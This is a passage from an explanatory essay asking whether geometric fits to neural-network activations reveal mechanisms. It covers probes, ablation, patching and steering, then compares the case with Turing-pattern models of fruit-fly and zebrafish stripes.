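# Does a geometric fit to learned features establish the mechanism that produces them?

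## What a geometric fit is, what a mechanism is, and how interventions are meant to connect them

A trained neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers, and researchers who plot those lists as points often find that the points form a regular figure. In a well-known example, the points for the months of the year lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order, in many language models. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, lists many more figures, including loops for weekdays and smooth curves for the years of history.

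The month circle is a geometric fit, which is a shape or formula that matches the arrangement of the observed points but does not explain what causes it. A stronger claim is that the network calculates with months by rotating around the circle, so that adding four months to March is a third of a full turn. Another is that training produced the circle for that purpose. Either claim could be true without the other, and a plot of the circle would look the same whichever was true.

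### Activations, features and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers. The model's layers then change this list one after another. The list at any stage is called an activation. An activation with two numbers could be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper. A language model's activations have thousands of numbers, so they are points in a space with thousands of dimensions, where distance and angle are defined in the usual way.

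Most current language models are transformers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of one transformer layer as a sum, which in slightly simplified notation is

h_after = h_before + attention(h_before) + MLP(h_middle),

where h_middle is h_before with the attention output already added. The attention part moves information between token positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the activation at each position separately. Since every layer adds to what it receives, a running total goes from the bottom of the network to the top. Researchers call this total the residual stream. The activation at layer twenty is the initial list plus everything that twenty layers have added to it, and so an experimenter can take out or exchange one contribution and leave the earlier ones in place.

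A neuron is a single unit inside an MLP. It forms a weighted sum of the incoming numbers and applies a simple nonlinear function, for example one that turns negative values into zero. Many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated things, so researchers began to look instead for directions, which are particular mixtures of all the numbers in an activation. Researchers again disagree about how necessary that move was. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as the directions that the usual method extracts. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything*, estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in one model have one main role. In the residual stream, by contrast, no operation singles out the individual numbers, as Barez and colleagues explain, so a circle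 there need not line up with any of them.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction, a small subspace or a curve in its activations. The month is one such property, and the circle is the curve that represents it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use "feature" for both the property and the internal pattern that represents it. Barez and colleagues set a stricter condition, that changing the pattern must also change the model's behaviour in the corresponding way, so a circle that the network never uses would not count as a feature.

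Plotting points that lie in thousands of dimensions requires choosing two or three directions to show. Principal component analysis first picks the direction along which the points vary most, then repeatedly picks the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. The method receives no information about the calendar, so a circle in calendar order on the leading components reflects how the points are actually arranged.

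A linear probe does receive that information. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds the results and a constant, and training adjusts the weights until the total matches a known label. Two probes, one trained to predict the cosine of a month's angle and the other the sine, will together place the months on a circle. But because each probe has thousands of weights and there are only twelve months, the two can put almost any twelve distinct points on a perfect circle, and can do so just as well with the months in scrambled order. A circle found this way therefore means little without a baseline, which is the same analysis run on shuffled or random data.

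Even a probe that passes this check supports only a limited conclusion. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that refuses some requests. If a probe on one layer predicts the refusals, refusal can be decoded from that layer. But the layer may not compute refusal, since an earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both this layer's activation and the refusal.

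### Formation and computation

A mechanism consists of parts whose activities and organisation produce a phenomenon. In a network, the parts may be neurons, attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) or directions, and the activities are the operations that link them. Researchers often represent a mechanism as a circuit, which is a subset of the network's components and the connections between them.

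The month circle presents two phenomena to explain, so there are two mechanisms to look for. One is formation, which is how training produces the circle, and the other is computation, which is how the trained network calculates and uses the circle while processing an input.

Evidence about how a circle forms need not bear on whether a model calculates with it. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circle of months to how often month names occur near one another in text. They find it even in simple word-embedding models, which learn only from these co-occurrences and do not answer questions or add months. If their account is right, the circle can form without any month arithmetic, and whether a larger model later calculates with it remains open. At least one larger model apparently does not calculate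 with it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found the circle in Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, but found that the model adds months as ordinary numbers.

The inference also fails in the other direction, because knowing how a network uses a circle doesn't establish how training produced the circle. Suppose an experimenter proved that a network answers calendar questions by rotating around its circle. Training might have formed the circle from word statistics and later built the rotation procedure on it, or the pressure to answer calendar questions might have produced both.

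The two kinds of claim also call for different experiments. To test an account of formation, researchers change the training data or objective, retrain the network, and check whether the shape still appears. To test an account of computation, they keep the trained weights fixed and alter the network's activations while it runs. Similarly, removing a part from an adult animal can show what the part does, but not how it developed in the embryo.

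### Ablation, patching and steering

An invented example is enough to define the three common interventions on a running network. Suppose a small network takes the name of a month and returns the hours of daylight in a northern town. Its last activation has two numbers, x and y, and the months lie on a perfect circle, with June at (1, 0), September at (0, 1), December at (−1, 0), March at (0, −1), and the others evenly spaced between them. The output is 12 + 4x, so June gives 16 hours, December gives 8, and July, at (0.87, 0.50), gives about 15.5.

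Ablation removes or silences a part to see what changes. Ablating x in the July run leaves (0, 0.50), and the output drops from 15.5 to 12. Ablating y leaves (0.87, 0), and the output stays at 15.5. The July output therefore depends on x but not on y, even though the circle fits perfectly and a probe would recover y without error. Similarly, in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Sai Sumedh R. (2026) found that a real model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compares numbers largely by straight-line representations, although curved ones are present.

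An experimenter can remove any direction v of length 1, not only an axis, by replacing the activation h with h − (v·h)v, where v·h measures how far h extends along v. This sets the component along v to zero, which is not always a neutral replacement. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average over a dataset slightly more principled, because an activation of zero has no special meaning. In the daylight network, the average of x over the year is zero, so both replacements give the same result. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for such experiments, warns that zero ablation by construction gives the network activations unlike those it normally produces.

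Activation patching replaces part of the activation on one input with the corresponding part from another. If the experimenter runs December, saves its x, and inserts it into the July run, the activation becomes (−1, 0.50) and the output becomes 8, exactly December's value. So x is sufficient to carry the answer from one run to the other. Feucht and colleagues give the general formula for patching within a chosen subspace:

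h_new = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o).

Here h_o is the activation from the run being altered, h_c is the activation from the donor run, and the columns of R are the chosen directions, written as orthogonal unit vectors. The formula replaces the component of h_o along those directions with that of h_c and leaves the rest of h_o unchanged.

Steering needs no donor, because the experimenter moves the activation by a chosen amount and checks whether the output changes as predicted. If the daylight network uses its circle to compute the answer, rotating the activation a quarter turn from July should give the answer for October, three months later. The rotation takes (0.87, 0.50) to (−0.50, 0.87), which is the point for October, and the output is 10 hours, as predicted. But the network computes that output by multiplying x by 4 and adding 12, with no step that rotates the activation.

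Goodfire reports a steering experiment on a small model that predicts the next picture of a car in a valley. The activations for different positions of the car formed a curved string. When the researchers moved an activation along the string, the car in the predicted picture moved smoothly over the hill. When they moved it in a straight line from one end to the other, the picture became garbled along the way. This is good evidence that the model's output depends on position along the string. It doesn't show how the model computes where the car goes next, or why training produced a string of that shape.

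### Needed parts and sufficient parts

In real networks, a part can be sufficient without being necessary, or the reverse. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate patching with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter saves the activations from one prompt, uses them to overwrite a selected part of the run on the other prompt, and compares the model's scores for "Rome" and "Paris".

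The direction of copying determines what the experiment tests. The clean prompt produces the behaviour of interest, and the corrupted prompt is an altered version of it. Copying from the clean run into the corrupted run tests whether the part is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether the behaviour depends on the part.

Suppose a later component C produces the right answer only if A and B both supply the right input. Restoring only one of them doesn't fix the answer because the other is still wrong, so the sufficiency test misses both. Corrupting either one breaks the answer, so the necessity test finds both. If C instead needs only one correct input, restoring either A or B fixes the answer and corrupting only one does no harm, so the sufficiency test finds both and the necessity test misses them. Heimersheim and Nanda note that trained models do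 contain such backup components. A null result from a single ablation can therefore mean either that a component does nothing or that another can replace it.

A sufficiency test can also miss earlier steps in the computation. In another of their invented circuits, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron then turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone restores the answer, because its saved value already contains the result of everything before it. The test therefore identifies a place the answer passes through, but doesn't show where the network computed it.

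Results also hold only for the inputs the experimenter tried. In the daylight network, x is zero for March and September, so anyone who tested only those two months would ablate x, see no change, and wrongly conclude that the network does not use x. The finding also depends on the pair of prompts. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre traces the parts that handle the landmark. To trace the parts that handle the language, the experimenter would swap the English sentence for its Italian translation.

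### Several mechanisms for one shape

A second network could have the same twelve points on the same circle as the daylight network, but store them in a table with their hours of daylight. Given an activation, it finds the nearest stored point and returns the hours listed there. The two networks give identical outputs for every unaltered month, and no analysis of the circle could tell them apart, but interventions on the July run sometimes can.

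| Intervention on July | Activation afterwards | Output of 12 + 4x | Output of the stored table |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.87, 0.50) | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| Ablate x | (0, 0.50) | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Steer by a quarter turn | (−0.50, 0.87) | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Ablate y | (0.87, 0) | 15.5 | 16.0 |
| Patch in x from December | (−1, 0.50) | 8.0 | 8.5 |

Ablating x has a large effect and the quarter turn succeeds exactly, but both mechanisms predict these results, so neither intervention helps to choose between them. Ablating y does help, because the mechanisms' predictions then differ by half an hour. This is the underdetermination problem. Several mechanisms can produce the same shape, and an intervention is evidence for one of them only where the others predict a different result. Joshi and colleagues call the hypotheses that a given set of tests cannot separate an equivalence class. They compare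 them to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on the average number of trials needed to establish a claim about a mechanism. The bound depends on D*, the average information per trial, under the best available experiment, that distinguishes the true mechanism from the closest one that would make the claim false. If D* is zero, no number of trials can establish the claim. If D* is positive, an experimenter who accepts an error probability of α needs on average at least log(1/α)/D* trials, or about 30 for an error probability of 5% and a D* of 0.1.

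They also trained thirty small networks to track whether a sequence of binary digits contains an odd number of ones. All thirty reached 100% accuracy. In ten networks, patching two units was enough to transfer the answer. Nineteen required three units, and one required four.

Interventions rule out some candidate mechanisms but may leave several. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments that found different circuits within one network that reproduce its behaviour, different interpretations of a single circuit, and different algorithms whose steps all matched the same network under causal tests.

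The same difficulty arises in explaining how the geometry forms. Either word statistics or training on calendar arithmetic could produce a circle of months, so the finished circle doesn't show which one did. Distinguishing them requires a change in training for which the two explanations predict different results, such as removing the arithmetic while keeping the word statistics the same.

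## The stripes of the fruit-fly embryo: a good fit and the wrong mechanism

Developmental biologists faced underdetermination in the 1980s when studying the embryo of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. A few hours after fertilisation, before any segments are visible, certain genes become active in seven evenly spaced bands around the body. Two equations from a 1952 theory could produce such bands. Several theorists took the match as evidence that the embryo makes its bands in the same way, but later experiments on the genes showed that it does not.

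### Turing's mechanism

The theory came from the mathematician Alan Turing, who asked how chemicals that diffuse and react could turn a uniform ball of cells into an organism with distinct parts. As Ball (2015) recounts in *Forging patterns and making waves from biology to geology*, Turing supposed that embryos contain substances he called morphogens, which trigger the development of particular tissues. Random motion makes their concentrations slightly uneven, and diffusion normally smooths them out. Turing showed that some pairs of reactions amplify the unevenness instead, and he worked out by hand the waves of concentration that would form in a ring of cells.

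The best-known version, which Alfred Gierer and Hans Meinhardt published in 1972, has an activator and an inhibitor. The activator speeds up the production of both substances. The inhibitor slows the production of the activator and diffuses faster than the activator. Suppose one spot has, by chance, slightly more activator than its surroundings. It makes more of both substances, but much of the inhibitor diffuses into the surrounding tissue. The activator therefore keeps rising at the spot and falls around it. Another peak can grow only farther away, where there is little inhibitor from the first.

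Let u and v be the small amounts by which the activator and the inhibitor differ from their steady, even levels. At first they change according to

∂u/∂t = au − bv + D_A∇²u

∂v/∂t = cu − dv + D_I∇²v,

where a, b, c and d are positive numbers. The activator promotes itself with strength a and the inhibitor with strength c, the inhibitor suppresses the activator with strength b, and an excess of inhibitor dies away at rate d. D_A and D_I are the diffusion rates, and ∇²u is positive where the surroundings hold more activator than the point itself. Hunding and Engelhardt (1995), in *Early Biological Morphogenesis and Nonlinear Dynamics*, give the conditions for a pattern, which in this notation are:

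- a < d and bc > ad, so that without diffusion every disturbance dies out;
- aD_I − dD_A > 2√(D_A D_I(bc − ad)), so that with diffusion some waves grow.

Together these require the inhibitor to diffuse faster than the activator and to limit itself more strongly than the activator promotes itself. Hunding and Engelhardt note that popular explanations usually leave out the second requirement.

For example, let a = 1, b = 1, c = 3, d = 2 and D_A = 1. A pattern appears only if the inhibitor diffuses at least about 7.5 times as fast as the activator. If it diffuses ten times as fast, waves between about 8 and 16 units long grow and all others shrink. Diffusion of the activator flattens the shorter waves, and in the longer ones the inhibitor does not spread far enough from the peaks to let them grow. A wave of about 11 units grows fastest and becomes dominant. Its growth eventually stops because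 of effects that these simplified equations leave out. Tissue 76 units long would have room for seven peaks, and tissue a fifth longer would have room for eight.

The four strengths are the same at every point of the tissue, so the third peak arises from the same reactions as the sixth. Experimenters later used this property to test the theory in the fruit fly.

### Seven stripes from a uniform start

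The genes are the pair-rule genes, so named because an embryo lacking one typically develops only half its segments. They include *even-skipped*, *hairy*, *runt* and *fushi tarazu*. A cell expresses a gene when it makes RNA, and usually protein, from it. At one stage, each of these genes is expressed in seven rings of cells. In an embryo about half a millimetre long, the *even-skipped* stripes are about 40 micrometres apart, according to Lacalli (2022), in *Patterning, From Conifers to Consciousness*.

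Akam (1987), in *The molecular basis for metameric pattern in the Drosophila embryo*, reviewed the evidence for Turing's mechanism beyond the even spacing of the stripes. At first, *hairy* is expressed almost uniformly over the whole egg, and *even-skipped* and *fushi tarazu* uniformly over the future segmented region, with no trace of stripes. The nuclei at this stage still share one cytoplasm, so molecules could in principle diffuse between them. A reaction-diffusion pattern also needs products that break down quickly compared with the time the pattern takes to form, and half of the *fushi tarazu* RNA disappears in about ten minutes. The rearmost *fushi tarazu* stripe is about twice as wide as the others, which also fits the mechanism, as one might expect a stripe with no neighbour behind it to be wider. Akam concluded that local order in the pattern probably depended on some reaction-diffusion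 mechanism.

Lacalli, a theorist who had already modelled pattern formation in algae, drew the same conclusion. He writes that he and others took the precise and nearly simultaneous stripes as "strong circumstantial evidence" for a kinetic mechanism, his term for a broader class that includes Turing's. In 1988 he, Wilkinson and Harrison published *Theoretical aspects of stripe formation in relation to Drosophila segmentation*.

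Meinhardt's 1985 and 1986 models of the fly were more elaborate. As Meinhardt later described them in *Hierarchical linkage of pattern-forming reactions to obtain a precise number of segments*, substances from the mother first divide the egg into a few broad regions, each with a different active "gap gene". The borders between these regions then start some of the pair-rule stripes, and the stripes' own activation and inhibition fill in the others.

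Several of his predictions were correct. He expected the loss of a gap gene to delete about twice as much of the body as the region where that gene is active, because both of the region's borders would disappear. The gap gene *Krüppel* is normally active across about 3.5 future segments, and a mutant without it lacks at least seven. He was also right that at least two gap-gene products take part in starting each stripe. But these successes all concern the broad regions and their borders, so they lend little support to the step in which stripes fill themselves in, the part of the model closest to Turing's mechanism.

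### Mutants that fitted either account

In Pacific Standard's *Eye on the Fly*, Akam recalls that Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard, the geneticist who led the search for genes that disturb the fly's segments, often talked with Meinhardt and expected to find Turing-type mechanisms. The first mutants seemed to confirm this, because a fault in one gene could change the pattern along the whole body. Embryos with no working *even-skipped* gene lose all segmental periodicity.

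Turing's equations predict this result if the gene makes the activator, because without an activator no wave grows and all seven stripes disappear together. But an embryo with a separate switch for each stripe would also lose every stripe without a working copy of the gene, because all the switches would turn on that same gene. The ablation therefore could not distinguish the two accounts.

Experiments that removed one gene and examined the stripes of another had a similar weakness. Akam reports that the *fushi tarazu* stripes are abnormal in embryos without *hairy*, *runt* or *even-skipped*. Parkhurst and Ish-Horowicz describe *fushi tarazu* as a secondary gene, which largely takes its pattern from the others. Its stripes form in the cells that express neither *hairy* nor *even-skipped*, so anything that disturbs those two patterns will also disturb the *fushi tarazu* stripes, whether or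 not the genes act on one another to form a wave.

The reverse experiment was more useful. Embryos without working *fushi tarazu* protein still form normal *hairy* stripes and switch on the *fushi tarazu* gene in its normal pattern. This ruled out *fushi tarazu* as part of the mechanism that creates the periodicity, but did not show what that mechanism is.

Someone who studied only the gene *fushi tarazu* could also have been misled. One small piece of DNA next to it, the "zebra element", is enough to produce striped expression, so they would have found a single control for the whole series of stripes, as one would expect from a Turing mechanism.

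### Evidence from regions and single stripes

Removing gap genes was a better test. In embryos without *Krüppel*, the patterns of *hairy* and *fushi tarazu* never resolve into stripes in the affected region, although stripes form elsewhere with altered spacing. A self-organising pattern should recover at least partly, and in Meinhardt's simulations the missing segments eventually formed, though in a disorganised way. He counts this mismatch among his model's failures. Akam had already concluded in 1987 that any self-propagating pattern must be "strictly limited".

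Meinhardt also cites an experiment on embryos that lacked all the mother's positional signals. *Krüppel* was active throughout the egg, and no periodic pattern formed. Turing's mechanism starts from uniformity and needs no such signals, so this result counts against a simple version of it. However, *Krüppel* protein represses some pair-rule stripes, so its presence throughout the embryo might have prevented a wave that could otherwise have formed.

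Regulatory DNA gave a more direct test. An enhancer is a stretch of regulatory DNA that binds proteins to control where and when a nearby gene is active. If a pair-rule gene took part in a Turing mechanism, its regulatory DNA would carry out the same reaction at every point along the embryo. Damage to that DNA should then alter the whole series of stripes, for instance by weakening every stripe or changing the spacing. If each stripe instead had its own enhancer, damaging one enhancer should remove only its stripe.

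Howard and Struhl (1990), in *Decoding positional information*, joined pieces of the regulatory DNA of *hairy* to a reporter gene, whose product can be stained, and checked where the stain appeared in the embryo. Each of the seven stripes depended on its own subset of DNA elements. They could split some of these controls into two parts, one that activated the gene over a broad region and another that repressed it at the edges, leaving a stripe. Earlier deletions in *hairy* and *even-skipped* had removed particular stripes, which also suggested that the stripes were controlled separately.

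The switches do not match the stripes one to one. *even-skipped* has five stripe enhancers for its seven stripes, and *Regulation of two pair-rule stripes by a single enhancer* (Small, Blair and Levine, 1996) describes one that produces stripes 3 and 7. This does not support the wave theory, because it is hard to see how a uniform reaction could link stripes 3 and 7 but leave out the three stripes between them.

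### How the embryo makes *even-skipped* stripe 2

Researchers worked out the second stripe of *even-skipped* in the most detail. Four proteins control it, none of which is itself distributed in seven stripes. Bicoid forms a gradient that is highest at the front of the egg, and Hunchback is present throughout the front half. Giant lies in front of the stripe and Krüppel lies behind it. In *Regulation of a segmentation stripe by overlapping activators and repressors* (1991), Stanojevic, Small and Levine linked the binding sites for these proteins directly to the stripe. Bicoid and Hunchback activate the gene by binding to their sites, while Giant and Krüppel bind to neighbouring sites and repress it, which sets the stripe's borders. The stripe appears where there is enough of both activators and too little of either repressor.

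A companion study, *Transcriptional regulation of a pair-rule stripe in Drosophila* (1991), used purified DNA and cultured cells to examine how the repressors work. Its results suggest that Giant and Krüppel interfere with activators bound at overlapping or nearby sites. Repression over such a short distance would explain how several enhancers can lie near the same gene without shutting one another down.

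Small, Blair and Levine (1992), in *Regulation of even-skipped stripe 2 in the Drosophila embryo*, then found that a 480-base-pair piece of DNA is both necessary and sufficient to drive a reporter gene within the limits of the natural stripe. Disrupting a single activator site severely reduced expression. This is hard to reconcile with Turing's mechanism, because the fragment produces one of the seven stripes from proteins whose distributions contain no such repeating pattern.

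Removing Bicoid altogether is far less informative than deleting one of its binding sites from the enhancer. Bicoid also switches on *hunchback* and helps position both repressors, so removing it disturbs all four inputs to stripe 2 at once. The resulting embryos lack the whole front half of the body plan, and Driever and Nüsslein-Volhard (1988) found a copy of the last *even-skipped* stripe at the front end. Deleting a Bicoid site leaves the four proteins where they were and changes only the enhancer's response to them.

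Giant is the clearest example of how much the two kinds of ablation can differ. Deleting its binding sites from the short enhancer made the stripe spread forward, as expected if Giant sets the front border. Removing the protein had a more confusing effect, which Wu described in 1998 and the Society for Developmental Biology's reference page *even-skipped* summarises. The gap between stripes 1 and 2 filled in at first, but then stripe 2 faded. Giant normally represses *Krüppel*, so without Giant, Krüppel protein spread forward over the stripe and repressed it. Lowering the level of Krüppel relieved the repression. An experimenter who looked only at the later stage and didn't know about Krüppel could easily have concluded that Giant activates stripe 2.

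Wu also made embryos produce extra Giant where stripe 2 lies. The stripe weakened only briefly, then recovered and spread backward by about two nuclei. *Krüppel* expression had retreated by about the same distance, which fits the view that Krüppel sets the rear border. But the stripe's weak response to Giant shows that Giant alone is not enough to set the front border. *Anterior repression of a Drosophila stripe enhancer requires three position-specific mechanisms* (2002) later attributed the front border to three mechanisms.

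The short enhancer also exaggerates some effects. In *Unified bursting strategies in ectopic and endogenous even-skipped expression patterns*, researchers disrupted the same three Giant sites within the complete regulatory region. Expression between stripes 1 and 2 lasted ten to fifteen minutes longer than normal, but the stripe spread forward less robustly than in the short version. The surrounding DNA apparently compensates for part of the damage. When the researchers deleted the enhancer for stripe 1, a dim stripe 1 remained. The match between enhancers and single stripes is therefore less exact than the early experiments suggested, but explaining these results doesn't require a wave.

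### Akam's verdict and Lacalli's reply

By 1989, before the detailed work on stripe 2, the deletions in *hairy* and *even-skipped* had changed Akam's mind. He summed up his new view in the title of a short *Nature* article, *Making stripes inelegantly*. The fly assembles its seven stripes piecemeal, from different combinations of proteins, although two equations could have produced them all at once. In *Eye on the Fly*, Akam remembers Nüsslein-Volhard saying that Meinhardt's models had misled them for years. The theoretical biologist Paulien Hogeweg still teaches the episode as the "Classical Modeling Fallacy". In her 2025 course *modeling development*, she warns that so many different mechanisms produce stripes that stripes alone can't support any inference.

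Some researchers still defended a Turing mechanism. In 1995, Hunding and Engelhardt accepted that local signals control particular stripes, but asked how independent switches could give several genes evenly spaced stripes, each set precisely offset from the others. They proposed that an underlying Turing wave spaces the stripes and local signals then act on it. They also showed that the steep, nearly on-off responses typical of gene control allow a Turing pattern even when the two substances diffuse at almost the same rate, which removed one common objection. Their question was fair, but it isn't evidence that the wave exists. *even-skipped* does promote its own expression, as a Turing mechanism requires, through a separate piece of DNA that helps to sharpen the stripes later on. But the mechanism also needs a long-range signal to space the stripes, and Meinhardt conceded in his later account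 that none had yet been found. He added that a simple Turing instability could never give exactly 14 stripes in only part of the embryo.

Lacalli explains the spacing differently. In a Turing mechanism, the fluctuations are chance differences in concentration, and the reactions select one pattern from them as the embryo develops. In the fly, he argues, the relevant fluctuations are genetic differences between individuals. Flies whose stripes formed less accurately left fewer descendants, and over many generations this selection refined the enhancers until the stripes were reliable. He writes that the process that suppresses errors "has already occurred" by the time an embryo forms its stripes, so it does not appear in any equation for the embryo's development.

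Comparisons between species support the idea that selection has kept the stripe in place. In work by Ludwig and colleagues, summarised by the Society for Developmental Biology, none of 16 binding sites in the stripe 2 enhancer was completely conserved across 13 species. Yet the enhancers of the four species they tested all produced the stripe at the same time and place in *D. melanogaster* embryos. The researchers then joined half of the *D. melanogaster* enhancer to the complementary half from *D. pseudoobscura*, whose lineage separated 40 to 60 million years ago. One hybrid shifted the stripe backward by about two cells, and the other widened it slightly at both borders. Each species had evidently accumulated changes that compensated for one another, and combining the halves separated those changes.

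Lacalli's reply explains how separate switches could produce such a regular result, but it doesn't support his original inference about what happens in the embryo. The comparison with Turing is also loose, because selection among flies has no preferred wavelength. It can account for the accuracy of the stripes but not for why there are seven. The fly's ancestry may partly explain the number. Many other insects add their segments one after another, and Lacalli suggests that the fly's lineage replaced an older, self-organising process with a faster one, which is an advantage for larvae that compete for rotting fruit. Akam also thinks that some ancestral repeating process probably underlies the fly's present controls. James Sharpe, a biologist who studies Turing patterns in limbs, goes further and says in *Eye on the Fly* that even the fly needs to be re-examined.

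## The stripes of fish skin: the right kind of mechanism in unexpected parts

Six years after Akam gave up the Turing mechanism in the fly, Kondo and Asai (1995) found much better support for it in a striped tropical fish. *A reaction–diffusion wave on the skin of the marine angelfish Pomacanthus* examines how the fish's stripes change as it grows. A mammal's coat pattern enlarges with the animal, but the angelfish's stripes keep the same spacing, so the pattern has to rearrange continually. A simulation based on Turing's theory correctly predicted the later patterns.

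Young semicircle angelfish have three stripes, which move apart as the fish grows until new ones form in the gaps (Discover, *Spots plus spots equals maze*). In the emperor angelfish, some stripes fork. *How animals get their skin patterns* (Kondo, Iwashita and Yamaguchi, 2009) shows a fork sliding along the body over 90 days, which adds a stripe while the spacing stays the same. The fork in the simulation slid in the same way.

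This is a stricter test than matching a finished set of stripes, which is what theorists of the fly had done. If the stripes have a preferred wavelength, a new one should appear wherever a gap grows too wide, which there would be no reason to expect if each stripe had its own switch. For example, if the preferred spacing is 11 units and growth widens a gap to 22, one new stripe midway restores the spacing.

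Kondo and Asai concluded only that a reaction-diffusion wave was "a viable mechanism" for the stripes. Their prediction about spacing and movement would be the same for any process in which a stripe reinforces itself nearby and suppresses other stripes farther away, whether or not that process consists of two diffusing chemicals.

### Killing cells to see where the stripes return

Later work moved to the zebrafish, for which geneticists have much better tools. Its stripes are made of pigment cells, mainly black melanophores and yellow xanthophores, along with reflective cells called iridophores. Fish that lack either melanophores or xanthophores never form clear stripes. Like the loss of *even-skipped* in the fly, this result has two possible explanations. The cells might create the pattern by acting on one another, or they might follow an invisible pattern already present in the tissue beneath,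 with each type keeping the other inside the boundaries set by that tissue.

The zebrafish's stripes normally stay in place as it grows, so researchers had to disturb them to choose between these accounts. If a map placed the stripes, they should return to their old positions. Kondo, Iwashita and Yamaguchi describe an experiment from 1975 in which Kirschbaum cut out a piece of skin and put it back at an angle. The broken ends of the stripes moved until they joined up again. In 2003, Parichy and Turner used a temperature-sensitive mutant to kill the pigment cells and then let them regrow. In the tail fin, the stripes came back with their usual spacing but often ran in the wrong direction.

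Yamaguchi, Yoshimoto and Kondo (2007), in *Pattern regulation in the stripe of zebrafish suggests an underlying dynamic and autonomous mechanism*, used a laser to destroy pigment cells more precisely. In fish aged 40 to 80 days, they killed the melanophores in the upper two black stripes and kept killing any that reappeared. Over the following weeks, the black stripe below bent and moved up into the empty space, and the spacing between stripes stayed normal. In another experiment, they cleared a rectangle of both black and yellow cells. Stripes of normal width grew back, but they formed a maze with no common direction. A simulated Turing system responded to the loss of the upper stripes in the same way as the fish.

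These results are hard to reconcile with a fixed map, under which an intact stripe should stay in place. They show that the pattern depends on interactions between pigment cells, but they do not identify those interactions.

### Measuring the effects at each distance

Nakamasu, Takahashi and colleagues (2009) used the laser to measure the interactions directly in *Interactions between zebrafish pigment cells responsible for the generation of Turing patterns*. To measure the short-range effects, they chose 20-day-old fish, in which scattered melanophores still lie in a region that xanthophores (yellow cells) are about to take over. They tracked 50 melanophores whose neighbouring xanthophores they left alone and 50 whose neighbouring xanthophores they killed. The first group had disappeared by day nine, while about half of the second group were still alive at day six.

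Melanophores and xanthophores eliminate each other at close range. Where the two types were mixed and the melanophores dominated, the xanthophores vanished, while those in a nearby area without melanophores stayed healthy.

Yellow cells kill melanophores right beside them but have the opposite effect at a distance. In eight fish aged 34 days, the team cleared the stripes on either side of a black stripe on the left flank and kept the right flank as a control. They killed new cells in the cleared stripes every day to keep them empty. Melanophores in the middle stripe then began to die, although the team had left that stripe intact. Melanophores evidently need yellow cells some way off to survive. Other ablations, in which the team counted the new melanophores that appeared in a cleared square, suggested that melanophores also hold back other melanophores at a distance.

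Together these effects amount to the short-range activation and long-range inhibition that Turing's mechanism requires. A melanophore that kills its yellow neighbours helps itself and other nearby melanophores, because those yellow cells would have killed them, but it also deprives more distant melanophores of yellow cells they need.

Nakamasu and colleagues found the sign and approximate range of each effect, and either could have contradicted the theory. If distant yellow cells had harmed melanophores as nearby ones do, this part of the long-range inhibition would have been missing.

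### Contacts between cells

The simulation in that study was still a conventional reaction-diffusion model, but the cells turned out to communicate by touch. When researchers grew the two cell types together in a dish, xanthophores repelled melanophores through short protrusions. The long-range effect works through long protrusions that melanophores extend into the neighbouring yellow stripe. *Studies of Turing pattern formation in zebrafish skin* (Kondo, Watanabe and Miyazawa, 2021) concludes that, strictly speaking, the stripes do not form by reaction and diffusion. The difference between short and long protrusions plays the role that the difference between diffusion rates plays in the conventional model.

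Zebrafish pigment cells also make two proteins that form channels between cells, and deleting the gene for either one produces wavy stripes or spots. In 2019, Usui and colleagues deleted both genes, then restored one protein only in melanophores and the other only in xanthophores. Kondo and colleagues report that normal stripes returned. This shows that one protein in each cell type is enough to produce normal stripes, but it doesn't show how signals through the channels control the cells.

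Yellow cells also send long-range signals to melanophores through thin protrusions called airinemes. Macrophages, which are immune cells, take hold of the tips of these protrusions and guide them to the melanophores. *CD44 facilitates adhesive interactions in airineme-mediated intercellular signaling* (2025) reports an attempt to disrupt airinemes by interfering with an adhesion protein. Interfering with it in the yellow-cell lineage alone, or in macrophages alone, caused no noticeable defect. Interfering with it in both left many melanophores behind in the yellow region, although the total number of melanophores did not change. The researchers think that after the single disruptions the remaining airinemes may have carried enough of the signal.

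A diffusing chemical is most concentrated at its source and fades with distance, while a long protrusion can have its strongest effect well away from the cell that extends it. *Self-organizing spots get under your skin* (2017) points out that diffusion models predict the overall pattern well but misstate how a cell's influence changes with distance. A researcher who took the model literally would also look for a diffusing chemical rather than protrusions. In Science News' *Pigment pas de deux puts stripes on zebrafish*, the biologist Enrique Salas Vidal says that the long search for diffusible signals had been less fruitful than expected.

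### A third cell type

The two-cell account also leaves out the iridophores. Kondo and colleagues call the iridophores' role "supplementary", because mutants without them have normal stripes on their fins, and fish with very few still form large spots on the body. Frohnhöfer, Krauss and colleagues (2013), in *Iridophores and their interactions with other chromatophores are required for stripe formation in zebrafish*, give them a much larger role. In fish that lacked one or two of the three pigment cell types, no type formed a pattern alone, and any two formed only residual stripes. Iridophores sustain melanophores and attract xanthophores. They also start stripe formation by appearing along the horizontal myoseptum, a sheet of tissue that runs lengthwise through the flank muscle.

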